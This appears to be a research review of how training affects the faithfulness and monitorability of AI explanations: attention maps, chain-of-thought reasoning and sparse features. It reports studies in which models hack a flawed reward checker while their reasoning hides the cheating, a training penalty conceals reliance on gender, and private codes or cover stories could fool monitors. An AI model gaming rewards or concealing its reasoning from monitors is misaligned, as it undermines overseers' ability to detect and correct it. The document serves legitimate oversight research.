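# When Do Explanations of AI Models Stay Informative Under Further Training?

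## What is an informative explanation, and what is selection pressure on it?

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of arithmetic operations, and the numbers in between are unlabeled. People who build or audit these systems therefore look for something that can explain a given output. Three candidates are relevant here for language models. Attention weights are numbers inside the network that set how much each input position counts at a given step. A chain of thought is reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. Sparse features are directions in the model's internal activity that a second network identifies. Each can be informative, but developers usually keep training a model after it works, and an explanation that was accurate for the old model may be wrong for the new one.

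*Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) gives a small example of this. It describes two classifiers with the same architecture, trained to tell surgeons from other physicians by their biographies. Both reached 96.4% accuracy, which they could not have done without using gender words such as "she" and "Mr." The first classifier placed 50.3% of its attention on those words. The second, which was trained with a penalty for attention on them, placed 0.08%. An auditor who had only the attention maps would detect the first classifier's reliance on gender words but miss the second's.

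### Faithful, plausible, legible, monitorable

An explanation is *faithful* if it reflects what produced the model's output, and *plausible* if people find it convincing. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) asked researchers to stop conflating the two. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation of it. They argued that an explanation that is convincing but unfaithful may be the worst case. They also rejected human judgement as a test of faithfulness, since anyone able to judge it would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

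Jacovi and Goldberg wanted faithfulness measured by degree, for a particular model and task or a particular region of inputs. An explanation approximates a computation, so it always loses something, and a critic can always find a counterexample. A graded measure, applied to one trained model at a time, leaves open that the first surgeon classifier's attention map is a fair account of that classifier. A stricter test, which they found in use in the literature, rules this out. It assumes that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way, so a method that explains two such models differently must be unfaithful. Attention fails this test on the surgeon classifiers, granting that their equal accuracy means much the same predictions. But the assumption is doubtful for this pair, because the penalty favored carrying gender information by another path in the second classifier.

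*Legible* means that a person can understand the explanation without special decoding. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) grades legibility from 0, for gibberish or the wrong language, to 4. A text can score 4 even if it is confused or contains nothing about the final answer. The paper separately grades *coverage*, which is whether the text contains every step a reader would need to arrive at the same output. Reasoning in a language the user cannot read scores badly on legibility but may still have full coverage.

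*Monitorability* is how well an observer can predict properties of a model's behaviour from what the observer can see, such as the model's written reasoning. It depends on the observer and the property, so the same text can be good evidence about one property and useless for another.

A medical experiment pulls these terms apart. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, gave the open model Qwen3-8B patient records with 22 attributes and asked it to choose among ten thyroid conditions. They sampled its reasoning and diagnosis in batches of 1,000, once with the full record and once with a single attribute deleted. Call the rate of correct diagnoses $p_1$ with the attribute and $p_0$ without it. Then

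$$R = \frac{\max(0,\; p_1 - p_0)}{p_1}$$

is the smallest share of correct answers that the attribute must have influenced. If accuracy is 50% with the attribute and 40% without it, $R$ is 20%. A second language model then read each chain of thought and judged whether the reasoning used the attribute. Where $\pi$ is the share of correct answers whose reasoning did so, the monitorability score is $\min(1, \pi/R)$.

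For the patient's sex, $R$ averaged at least 19%, and the score was close to zero. The model almost never wrote that sex was a reason for its answer. Bürger and colleagues kept only cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of reaching the diagnosis without writing anything, so the reasoning was *consequential* in this report's terms: the output depended on it. When they added the patient's sex only after the reasoning had settled on an answer, the effect shrank to about 7% of its full size. That suggests sex was shaping the reasoning as the model wrote it, even though the model didn't give it as a reason. So readable reasoning can omit an influence on the answer even when the answer depends on that reasoning. One weakness of the score is that a model would get full marks for naming every attribute as influential.

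### Where the three kinds of explanation come from

Attention weights are part of the computation. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all leading language models, and built it around this operation:

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Each position in the text has a key vector $k_i$ and a value vector $v_i$. A position that gathers information has a query vector $q$. The network takes the dot product of $q$ with every key and divides by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the length of the key vectors, to keep the products from growing too large. The softmax function turns the results into positive weights $\alpha_i$ that sum to one, and the output is the weighted sum $\sum_i \alpha_i v_i$. Vaswani and colleagues mentioned that a side benefit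 of the design might be more interpretable models.

Attention weights look like an explanation because there is one per position and the network really uses them. But the weight on a position doesn't necessarily show how much the word there matters. Pruthi and colleagues point out that attention usually acts on vectors that already contain information from neighbouring words, so a high weight on "practises" may bring in information from the "Ms." before it. The length of $v_i$ also matters, because a small weight on a very long vector can contribute as much as a large weight on a short one.

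A chain of thought is text that the model writes and then reads. Given a prompt $x$, the model samples reasoning $z$ from $\pi_\theta(z \mid x)$ and then an output $o$ from $\pi_\theta(o \mid x, z)$, with the same parameters $\theta$ both times. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes this text as working memory. Within one pass through a Transformer, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. A result from a late layer can reach an earlier layer only if the model writes it as text and reads it back, so any long enough chain of serial steps must go through the text at some point. People may not be able to understand that text, because a model could in principle use words with meanings of its own, as the paper acknowledges.

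Sparse features come from outside. Researchers record a model's activations, the vectors $\mathbf{x}$ that it computes at some layer, and train a separate network called a sparse autoencoder to rebuild them. In the notation of He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, the encoding and the reconstruction are

$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

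and the standard loss is $\lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert \mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) \rVert_1$. Here $\sigma$ is a function that sets negative inputs to zero. The first part of the loss demands an accurate copy, and the second charges for every active entry of $\mathbf{f}$. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is then a candidate feature. For a model with 1.7 billion parameters, He and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 features and aimed for only 80 or 160 active on a given token (a word or piece of a word).

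That loss does not measure whether features make sense to people, and a low loss does not guarantee that they do, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes. The model stays frozen while the autoencoder learns, according to *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026). A dictionary of features therefore describes one model at one moment and does not update if the model later changes.

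### What each stage of training scores

Pretraining trains a model to predict the next token. For a text $x_1, \dots, x_T$, it adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to increase $\sum_t \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$, the summed log-probability of the text's tokens, each given the ones before it. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same kind of score on a narrower target. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes it as raising the likelihood of curated responses given their prompts. If those responses contain worked reasoning, the score covers the reasoning too.

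Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) scores a response by how much people would like it. People compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the language model to get high predicted ratings, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that when developers train for mathematics or code, a checker replaces the reward model. The checker might compare a number with the known solution or run a program's tests. A reward that depends only on the final answer or action is called an outcome reward.

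Distillation scores a model on how closely it imitates another model's outputs or internal states. The Chinese company DeepSeek made small reasoning models this way, fine-tuning them on roughly 800,000 samples curated with its large model R1. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that they outperformed small models the company trained directly by reinforcement learning.

### Direct and incidental pressure

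Selection pressure on an explanation is any consistent effect of training that makes some explanations more likely than others. The pressure is *direct* when a reward or loss takes the explanation itself as its input, and *incidental* when it comes from training aimed at something else. DeepSeek's large model received both. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists five rewards:

| Reward | What the score covers | Pressure on the reasoning |
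|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The final answer | Incidental |
| Format | The tags that mark off the reasoning | Direct, on layout only |
| Language consistency | The share of words in the reasoning that are in the target language | Direct |
| Helpfulness | The final summary | Incidental |
| Harmlessness | The reasoning and the summary together | Direct |

DeepSeek limited the helpfulness reward to the summary to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. Its harmlessness reward covered the whole response, including the reasoning, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the second round of reinforcement learning. R1's reasoning therefore did not develop under outcome rewards alone. Its predecessor, R1-Zero, comes much closer to that description because it had only the accuracy and format rewards.

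Direct pressure need not be harmful. The language reward made R1's reasoning easier to read but slightly reduced its performance, and it had no bearing on whether the text was faithful. Supervised fine-tuning on written reasoning is also direct pressure. Incidental pressure is not always weak. Korbak and colleagues point out that the same parameters produce both the reasoning and the answer, so a reward for agreeable answers could also change the reasoning.

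Ordinary training puts only incidental pressure on attention weights, because the loss depends on the model's output and the weights change only as far as that helps reduce the loss. The penalty on gender words applied direct pressure. Sparse features usually face no direct pressure because they don't exist until researchers extract them, but a developer can apply it by adding a loss on a feature's activity.

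### The claim under test and its rival

The claim is that the same kind of explanation in the same architecture can be faithful or unfaithful, depending on what training rewarded and penalised. Pruthi and colleagues came close to this claim in 2019, when they wrote that any insight from attention would depend on knowing the training objective. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) makes a version of it for written reasoning. The paper treats the chain of thought as a representation that training shapes to produce high-reward outputs and that a monitor later uses for a different purpose. Whether this works depends on whether training happened to keep the information the monitor needs.

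The rival view is that a model's architecture, rather than its training, determines whether its explanations are informative. Jacovi and Goldberg discuss an early form of this view, Cynthia Rudin's case for models that are interpretable by design. They reply that "inherently interpretable" is a claim to verify like any other, since people believed it of attention until they tested it. Korbak and colleagues, who also worry about training, give a better argument for architecture. No reward can add layers to a Transformer, so on hard enough tasks the model has to write out some of its reasoning. A model designed to reason in internal vectors would not have to, however its developers trained it.

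Both views could be partly right. The architecture could determine what information must pass through the explanation, while training determines whether a reader would recognise it there.

Two kinds of comparison would distinguish the views. The first holds the architecture fixed and varies the objective. If explanations stay equally informative across objectives, that is evidence against the claim. The surgeon classifiers are already evidence against pure architectural determinism, but they show only that a misleading map is possible, since their makers set out to produce one. Ordinary training stages are a fairer test. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) makes such a test possible by releasing the data and intermediate checkpoints for every stage of a model family. The family includes a version that writes out its reasoning, one that answers without it, and one that went straight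 to reinforcement learning, all trained from the same base model.

The other comparison, which varies the architecture and holds the objective fixed, is harder to do cleanly. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) compares a diffusion model, which refines many tokens at once, with Gemma, which writes them one after another. The two were about equally monitorable. That is mild evidence against the architectural view, but diffusion models also learn from a different loss, so both the architecture and the objective differ. DiffusionGemma's reasoning was also shorter, and shorter reasoning tends to be less monitorable.

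Faithfulness is hard to measure in both designs. Nobody can observe a model's true reasoning process, so every test is a proxy, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that the results can vary across tasks and models. A useful before-and-after comparison therefore needs the same proxy on the same tasks. It also needs some control for accuracy, because training that makes a model better at a task may also let it solve the task without writing out its reasoning. The written reasoning could then lose its value to a reader even though no reward was ever applied to it.

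## Why would training leave an explanation informative, and what would make it stop?

Rewarding correct answers can keep a model's written reasoning informative, even if nobody intends it, as long as the model needs the text to reach those answers. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar and colleagues generalize this idea using transfer learning, the study of when something learned for one task helps with another. In their account, the source task is producing a high-reward output, and the target task is predicting a property of that output from the reasoning, such as whether a program cheats on its tests.

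Reasoning shaped by the source task should serve the target task if it keeps the distinctions the observer cares about and keeps them in a form the observer can read. Anwar and colleagues cite an older study of 26 computer-vision tasks, in which transfer varied widely between pairs of tasks and depended on these same two conditions.

An outcome reward guarantees neither. For prompt $x$, reasoning $z$ and output $o$, the overall probability of the output is

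$$\pi(o \mid x) = \sum_z \pi(z \mid x)\,\pi(o \mid x, z)$$

and the expected reward depends only on the left-hand side. Suppose training swapped the meanings of two phrases, so that the model wrote "general solution" before hard-coding the answers and "hard-coded answers" before solving the problem properly. The outputs and the reward would stay the same, but a monitor that took the words at face value would be wrong every time. Anwar and colleagues call this a private code. Pretraining on human text makes one unlikely at the outset, because it gives words their usual meanings both when the model writes them and when it reads them. But an outcome reward does nothing to correct a drift away from those meanings.

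### How much an explanation reveals

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, give the first condition a number. For a prompt $X$, an explanation $Z$ and an output $O$, the conditional mutual information is

$$I(O;Z \mid X) = H(O \mid X) - H(O \mid X, Z)$$

where $H$ is entropy, the average uncertainty that remains. The formula compares how unsure an observer is about the output after reading only the prompt with how unsure the observer is after reading the explanation too.

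If a model chooses between two options with equal probability, the prompt alone leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the choice. An explanation that always reveals the choice removes that uncertainty, so it carries 1 bit of information. If the explanation names the wrong option 10% of the time, the remaining uncertainty is $-0.1\log_2 0.1 - 0.9\log_2 0.9 \approx 0.47$ bits, and the explanation carries about 0.53 bits. An explanation that is always the same carries 0 bits, however sensible it sounds. One that always names the wrong option still carries 1 bit, because an observer who knows the pattern can reverse it. The measure therefore reflects how strongly the text and the output depend on each other, not whether the explanation is honest.

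An explanation also can't add more information about the model's choice than the prompt leaves uncertain. If the model picks one of two options 99% of the time, even a perfectly accurate explanation can add only 0.08 bits. So mutual information can fall during training just because the model has become more predictable.

The formula used by Anwar and colleagues also suits written reasoning better than attention weights or sparse features. In a classifier like the one for surgeons, the input completely determines the attention weights, so $I(O;Z \mid X)$ is zero however good the attention map is. The same is true of sparse features within a single pass through a network. Both may still be useful because they let an observer easily read something that would otherwise require working through the whole computation. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis leaves out computational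 advantages of this kind.

### Necessary but not sufficient

A monitor usually wants to know one thing about the output and not the whole of it. Call that property $Y$, for example whether a program hard-codes its answers. When $Y$ depends only on the output and the prompt, the information splits in two:

$$\underbrace{I(O;Z \mid X)}_{\text{whole output}} = \underbrace{I(Y;Z \mid X)}_{\text{property}} + \underbrace{I(O;Z \mid X, Y)}_{\text{the rest}}$$

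The first term on the right is what the reasoning reveals about the property, and the second is what it reveals about everything else in the output. Anwar and colleagues prove that reading the reasoning can improve an ideal monitor's accuracy by at most $\sqrt{2\,I(Y;Z \mid X)}$, with information in nats (1 bit is about 0.69 nats). If $I(O;Z \mid X)$ is zero, both terms are zero and the reasoning cannot help the monitor. A positive total doesn't guarantee that it will help, because the second term may account for all of the information. For example, reasoning that always reveals whether a program will use a loop or recursion, but never whether it will cheat, is informative about the output but useless for detecting cheating.

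The bound is loose when the reasoning reveals a lot. For the explanation that carries 1 bit, it allows a gain of 118 percentage points, but the true gain is 50. The bound is more useful when the information is close to zero, since 0.001 nats limits the gain to about 4.5 points. Accuracy can also stay the same when the reasoning is informative. Suppose a model cheats 10% of the time, and half of its reasoning texts indicate a 20% risk of cheating while the other half indicate none. The best guess is "no cheating" in every case, so accuracy is 90% with or without the reasoning, even though an auditor could use the reasoning to decide which half to check.

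This result qualifies a popular argument for relying on written reasoning, which is that a model that has to reason in text has to reveal what it is doing. If the model needs the text, $I(O;Z \mid X)$ is positive, but that doesn't determine which term the information falls in. In the thyroid experiment by Bürger and colleagues, the diagnosis depended on the reasoning, yet the reasoning left out the influence of the patient's sex. Positive information also doesn't show that the model needed the text, since a model can write down an answer it has already reached.

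Anwar and colleagues identify two errors that explain why a real monitor performs worse than the ideal one. The *information gap* is the difference between what the monitor predicts the model will do after a given piece of reasoning and what the model does. *Elicitation error* is the monitor's failure to judge the property correctly even when given the output. Both are average KL divergences, which measure how far one probability distribution is from another. If $G$ is the information gap and $E$ the elicitation error, the monitor's accuracy is at most $\sqrt{2(G+E)}$ below the ideal monitor's.

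A private code creates an information gap. A copy of the model acting as the monitor would not have this gap, which fits an earlier finding that a model trained to hide messages in its reasoning is its own best monitor. A cover story that leads the monitor to classify hard-coding as legitimate creates elicitation error instead. Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to be the larger problem for now, because current models are poor at hiding messages in text. Further training can worsen either problem without removing any information from the reasoning.

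Anwar and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning on hard mathematics problems, using a checker deliberately flawed to accept any negative number. The prompt hinted at this flaw. Apart from a reward for layout, the training scored only the answers. By the end, the model exploited the flaw on 99% of problems, and a monitor that read its reasoning judged correctly only 32% of the time. The reasoning often contained correct intermediate steps, followed by an answer that did not follow from them. A judge model still rated the reasoning 3.97 out of 4 for legibility.

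On short programming tasks, the same kind of reward led to cheating on 96% of tasks. The monitor was right 92% of the time there, but calling every response a cheat would have been slightly more accurate. The monitor's instructions also counted a missing general solution as cheating, and the reasoning scored only 0.81 out of 4 for coverage. The monitor may therefore have been reacting to how little the model wrote rather than to any admission of cheating.

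### A toy model of selection

Information theory can describe how informative an explanation is before and after training, but it doesn't predict whether training will make the explanation more or less informative. A toy model helps with that, though its numbers are invented and don't estimate any real training run.

Suppose a model mixes two policies that earn the same task reward. The candid policy reveals the property the observer wants to know, and the silent policy leaves it out. Something in training penalises the candid policy slightly, by an average of $\varepsilon$ per update. In the replicator equation, which researchers use to model both evolution and learning, each update adds a policy's reward to its logit, the number that sets its probability, as *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) explains. After $T$ updates the log-odds against candour are therefore

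$$L_T = L_0 + T\varepsilon$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.0001$ and 100,000 updates, the shift is 10, which multiplies the odds of silence by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. A model that began with 99 candid responses for every silent one would end with about 220 silent responses for every candid one. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1, the penalty is equivalent to losing one correct answer in 10,000.

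Now suppose that abandoning the candid explanation also makes the model slightly worse at the task, at a cost of $c$ per update:

$$L_T = L_0 + T(\varepsilon - c)$$

Candour becomes more common whenever $c$ is larger than $\varepsilon$. If $c$ were 0.0002, or one extra wrong answer in 5,000, the odds would change from 22,000 to 1 against candour to 22,000 to 1 in favour. So even a slight reliance on the explanation can keep it informative despite a small penalty.

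The loss in task performance from dropping the reasoning, $c$, may change during training. *Physics of RL*, a post from March 2026, presents a more detailed model of the same type in which each way of reasoning improves with practice. A silent policy that starts out worse at the task could then catch up, which would reduce $c$ to zero and leave only the penalty. This loss also preserves only the parts of the reasoning that help with the task. If a model can write equally useful reasoning without mentioning one embarrassing influence, it loses no performance by leaving that influence out, even if dropping the reasoning altogether would make it much worse at the task.

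Real networks sometimes behave like a mixture of policies that training reweights. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built such a mixture in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. They fine-tuned a small Gemma model on transcripts from two characters, Alice and Bob. Alice answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and Bob did the reverse. The fine-tuned model used each name about half the time. They then ran reinforcement learning on A questions, rewarding correct answers but not the choice of name. The model came to call itself Alice every time, and its accuracy on B questions fell from 40% to zero, although the questions were identical apart from the label. In a variant, one policy reasoned in English and the other in Chinese, and training on either label again ruined performance on the other. A reward on answers can therefore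 select a style of reasoning that happens to come with the right answers. The researchers designed these models to be mixtures, though, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary models behave like this.

Barzdukas and colleagues also analysed ordinary gradient ascent, in which, unlike in the replicator equation, a policy's update shrinks as the policy gets rarer. For the two policies here, the log-odds then move by $2p(1-p)\varepsilon$ per update, where $p$ is the share of silent responses. Starting from even odds, the same penalty over the same 100,000 updates gives odds of about 15 to 1 against candour, rather than 22,000 to 1. Starting from 99 to 1 in favour of candour, it only lowers the odds to about 79 to 1. The toy model's result therefore has the same direction under this learning rule, but the effect is much smaller.

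### Four questions for the evidence

The four questions below apply to any training run. The first two are about the cost $c$, and the last two are about the penalty $\varepsilon$.

1. Is the explanation consequential? If the output doesn't depend on it, the model loses nothing by changing it.
2. Is there an alternative route? A model may use its explanation today and still be able to carry the same information some other way, as the second surgeon classifier did. The cost is then only whatever it takes to switch.
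3. Does training score the explanation, even indirectly? Rewards on outputs alone can do this in at least two ways, according to *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*.
4. Does candour lower the score? A reward model that reads the reasoning will probably not mind candid algebra, but it may well mark down a candid plan to cheat.

The fourth question needs a separate answer for each property, because the same training could leave reasoning that reveals the method but not the motive.

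### Where the toy model could go wrong

The toy model is too optimistic in predicting no change when the penalty is zero. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, a 2026 post from an AI safety research group, simulated training in which two strategies earned the same reward and a third earned less. Whichever of the two equally rewarded strategies was more common at the start increased its lead. When they started out equally common, chance in the early samples determined which took over, so the outcome varied between runs. As Geodesic points out, reward functions usually ignore how a model reasons, so this situation could be common. Training may therefore make a model that starts out candid more so, while a model that is candid half the time may stop being candid by chance.

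The toy model also assumes that the penalty pushes the same way throughout, whereas in practice it would come with noise. Suppose each update uses 1,000 responses, split evenly between the two policies, and half of them are correct. Chance alone produces a difference of about 0.03 between the policies' average rewards, some 300 times the penalty. Over 100,000 updates these differences partly cancel, but they still add up to about 10 in the log-odds, as large as the total effect of the penalty. A single run could easily end with the candid policy ahead. A penalty this small would show up as a tendency across many runs, and developers rarely repeat a large training run.

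Some training algorithms change the size of the penalty. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Anwar and colleagues used, samples several responses to a prompt and compares each reward with the group's average. The standard version then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two responses, this leaves only the sign of the difference. If both answers are correct and one loses 0.0001 of reward for candour, training pushes the model away from that answer as strongly as if it had been wrong. In larger groups, the division can also turn very small differences into values of order one, according to *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), though it magnifies noise in the same way.

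This matters most on prompts where every answer in the group is right or every answer is wrong. When half are right, the standard deviation is about 0.5, so the division only doubles the penalty. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) found a similar magnification in training for recommendation systems. One run became unstable, but another with a control on length trained normally, and the paper calls the magnification a worst case. Still, a tiny penalty can have a larger effect than its size suggests.

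Training can also only reinforce responses that the model sometimes produces. If silent responses start at one in a billion and training samples 100 million responses, the chance of seeing one is about 10%. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a 2025 essay on what reinforcement learning favours, suggests that many current models finish training without some forms of cheating that would have been rewarded, because they never tried them. An explanation could likewise survive because the model never tried silent reasoning. But this protection is unreliable, because a network doesn't store its policies separately. *Physics of RL* includes a term for habits that spread from one training environment to another, so silent reasoning that earns reward in one environment might become more common in others where the model had never tried it.

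The assumption that does most to produce the 22,000 is the absence of any pull towards the starting model. Developers often add one, by subtracting $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the current model $\pi$ and the starting model $\pi_0$ from the reward. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy under this objective:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{R(y \mid x)/\beta}$$

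Here $y$ is the whole response and $R$ is its reward. If a candid response earns $\varepsilon$ less than a silent one, the log-odds of silence over candour at the optimum are $\varepsilon/\beta$ higher than in the starting model, and more updates don't raise them further. With $\varepsilon = 0.0001$ and $\beta = 0.01$, the shift is 0.01, which changes the odds by 1%. Reaching the factor of 22,000 would take a penalty of 0.1. The same limit applies to $c$, so under strong regularisation a small penalty and a small task cost barely change the explanation from the starting model's.

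The limit weakens as $\beta$ gets smaller. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that as $\beta$ approaches zero, the model concentrates on the highest-reward responses among those the starting model could produce. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the KL term only opposes the reward's pull towards a single outcome, so developers have to tune it carefully.

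The choice of reference model in the KL term also matters. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) proposes a method in which the reference is the checkpoint that collected the latest data, and newer checkpoints keep replacing it. The formula for the best policy has the same form, but each round starts from the result of the previous one. If every round reached its optimum, $n$ rounds would shift the log-odds by $n\varepsilon/\beta$, and the penalty would accumulate as it does in the toy model.

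## What happens to attention weights when the training objective changes?

Attention weights are the easiest of the three kinds of explanation to study under different objectives, because researchers can train the same small text classifier several times, changing only the loss, and compare the weights. Most of this work appeared between 2019 and 2022, and it began with a dispute about classifiers that had received only ordinary training.

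### The dispute over ordinary training

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested classifiers built on a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text in both directions and produces a vector, called a hidden state, for each word. An attention layer takes a weighted sum of the hidden states, and a final layer turns the sum into a prediction. Because the BiLSTM reads the whole text first, each word's hidden state can hold information about all the other words.

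Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of how much each word matters. They compared the weights with gradients, which show how strongly the prediction responds to a small change in each word. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and near 0 when they are unrelated. It averaged 0.37 on IMDb film reviews and about 0.1 on a task of separating hockey posts from baseball posts.

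In "Attention is not Explanation", Jain and Wallace also expected very different attention weights to produce a different prediction. They kept a trained model's other parameters fixed and searched for weights as far as possible from the real ones that left the prediction nearly unchanged, and they often found some. One scathing review scored 0.01 both when the weight was on "waste" and when it was on "was".

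Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the first result but not the second. A trained model computes its attention weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace had overwritten the weights one text at a time, so they had not shown that any trained model would produce the substitutes. An average IMDb review has 179 words and the prediction is a single number, so it's not surprising that many weightings lead to the same prediction. The objection seems right, because an auditor only sees weights that a model produces, as Pruthi and colleagues also pointed out.

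Wiegreffe and Pinter then proposed their own tests. In the simplest, they trained the same classifier with all attention weights forced to be equal. On AG News, a task of sorting world news from business news, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall, with 1 as the best value) was 0.964 with learned weights and 0.960 with equal ones. On IMDb the scores were 0.902 and 0.879, and on hospital records of possible diabetes, 0.775 and 0.706. Where equal weights do as well as learned ones, a model gains little from learning useful weights, so Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped both of their news datasets.

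In another test they used the weights from one model to guide a simpler one. The simpler model processes each word separately, with no access to its neighbours, and takes its attention weights from outside. If weights from a BiLSTM help it, they must say something about which words matter. For comparison, Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained an adversarial BiLSTM with the loss

$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

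where $\hat{y}_b$ and $\alpha_b$ are the ordinary model's predictions and attention weights, and $\hat{y}_a$ and $\alpha_a$ are the adversarial model's. TVD, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the predictions are. Training therefore pushed the adversarial model to make the same predictions with different attention. The simpler model's F1 scores were as follows:

| Source of the guiding weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST (film reviews) | IMDb |
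|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| BiLSTM, ordinary training | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| BiLSTM, adversarial training | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The IMDb column is good evidence that training determines whether an explanation is informative. With the same setting of λ, the adversarial BiLSTM scored 0.905 on IMDb, about as well as the ordinary one. The two models shared an architecture and made nearly the same predictions, but the ordinary model's attention weights helped the simpler model, while the adversarial model's weights made it perform worse than it did with no guidance.

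The results in the other columns are less consistent. For anemia, the adversarial weights were as useful as the ordinary ones, perhaps because the two differed less. On the diabetes records, where a few words are enough to identify the positive cases, changing the attention weights lowered the adversarial model's own F1 to 0.690. Chance also affected the weights. When Wiegreffe and Pinter retrained the ordinary model with the same objective from different random starting points, the attention maps for patients without diabetes varied widely.

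The guide test shows that the weights pick out words that are useful for the task, but not quite that the BiLSTM used those words. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, came closer to testing this. They masked the 10% of words with the most attention, retrained the model, recomputed the attention, and repeated this until no words were left. If attention finds the words that matter, accuracy should fall faster than when random words are masked. On their scale, 0% means no better than random, and 100% means that the first round of masking lowers accuracy as much as masking every word. Attention in a BiLSTM scored 67% on diabetes, 30% on IMDb, 16% on SST and 8% on anemia. So after ordinary training, attention was fairly faithful on some tasks and barely faithful on others.

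Madsen and colleagues object that experiments that change the loss no longer study the standard model. This objection is fair if the question is whether standard attention is faithful, but it doesn't apply to the claim that training with a different loss changes the answer. Their own method can't settle that claim either, because it retrains the model at every step and therefore scores an architecture together with its training recipe rather than any one trained model.

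### A penalty on attention

Wiegreffe and Pinter pushed attention away from wherever it had been. The penalty that Pruthi and colleagues used on the surgeon classifiers is more targeted, and closer to what a developer with something to hide would do. It adds one term to the ordinary loss $\mathcal{L}$:

$$\mathcal{L}' = \mathcal{L} - \lambda \log(1 - \alpha^{\top} m)$$

The vector $m$ has a 1 for each forbidden word and a 0 for every other word, so $\alpha^{\top} m$ is the total attention on forbidden words. The added term is about $0.70\lambda$ at the ordinary classifier's 50.3% and about $0.0008\lambda$ at the penalised classifier's 0.08%. This loss discourages only attention at the positions of the gender words, not the use of gender itself.

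Both classifiers were BiLSTMs with 96.4% accuracy, while a third, trained on biographies without gender words, reached 93.3%. The penalised classifier, like the other one, therefore got about three points of accuracy from gender, although almost none of its attention was on gender words. Pruthi and colleagues had made gender more predictive than it would normally be by discarding nine in ten biographies of female surgeons and male physicians.

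The three-point gap is modest, but another of their tasks gives clearer evidence. They labelled Wikipedia biographies as male or female using only the pronouns in them. A BiLSTM reached 63.3% accuracy without the pronouns and 100% with them, placing 96.8% of its attention on the pronouns when they were present. The penalty reduced that share to less than a millionth of a percent, and accuracy stayed at 100%.

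These figures describe what a determined developer can achieve, not the average effect of a penalty. Pruthi and colleagues compared the models they had after each pass through the training data. Among those within 2% of the original accuracy, they kept the one with the least attention on forbidden words.

They also checked whether the altered maps would fool people. Three graduate students looked at 50 predictions from each model, with words highlighted according to the attention weights, and said whether they thought gender had influenced each prediction. They said yes for 66% of the ordinary model's predictions and none of the penalised model's. The students also rated, on a four-point scale, how well the highlighted words captured what drove the predictions. The ordinary maps scored 3.00 and the penalised ones 2.67. Maps from a model trained by Wiegreffe and Pinter's method scored 1.00,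 because most of the attention fell on a single uninformative word.

Three readers are too few for the difference between 3.00 and 2.67 to mean much. The drop from 66% to zero is stronger evidence, since the three agreed almost perfectly. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, the penalised maps were nearly as plausible as the ordinary ones, but they left out an influence that the ordinary ones showed. The more selective penalty produced the more dangerous explanation because it left attention on words like "medicine", which do help to predict the occupation.

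### Where the information went

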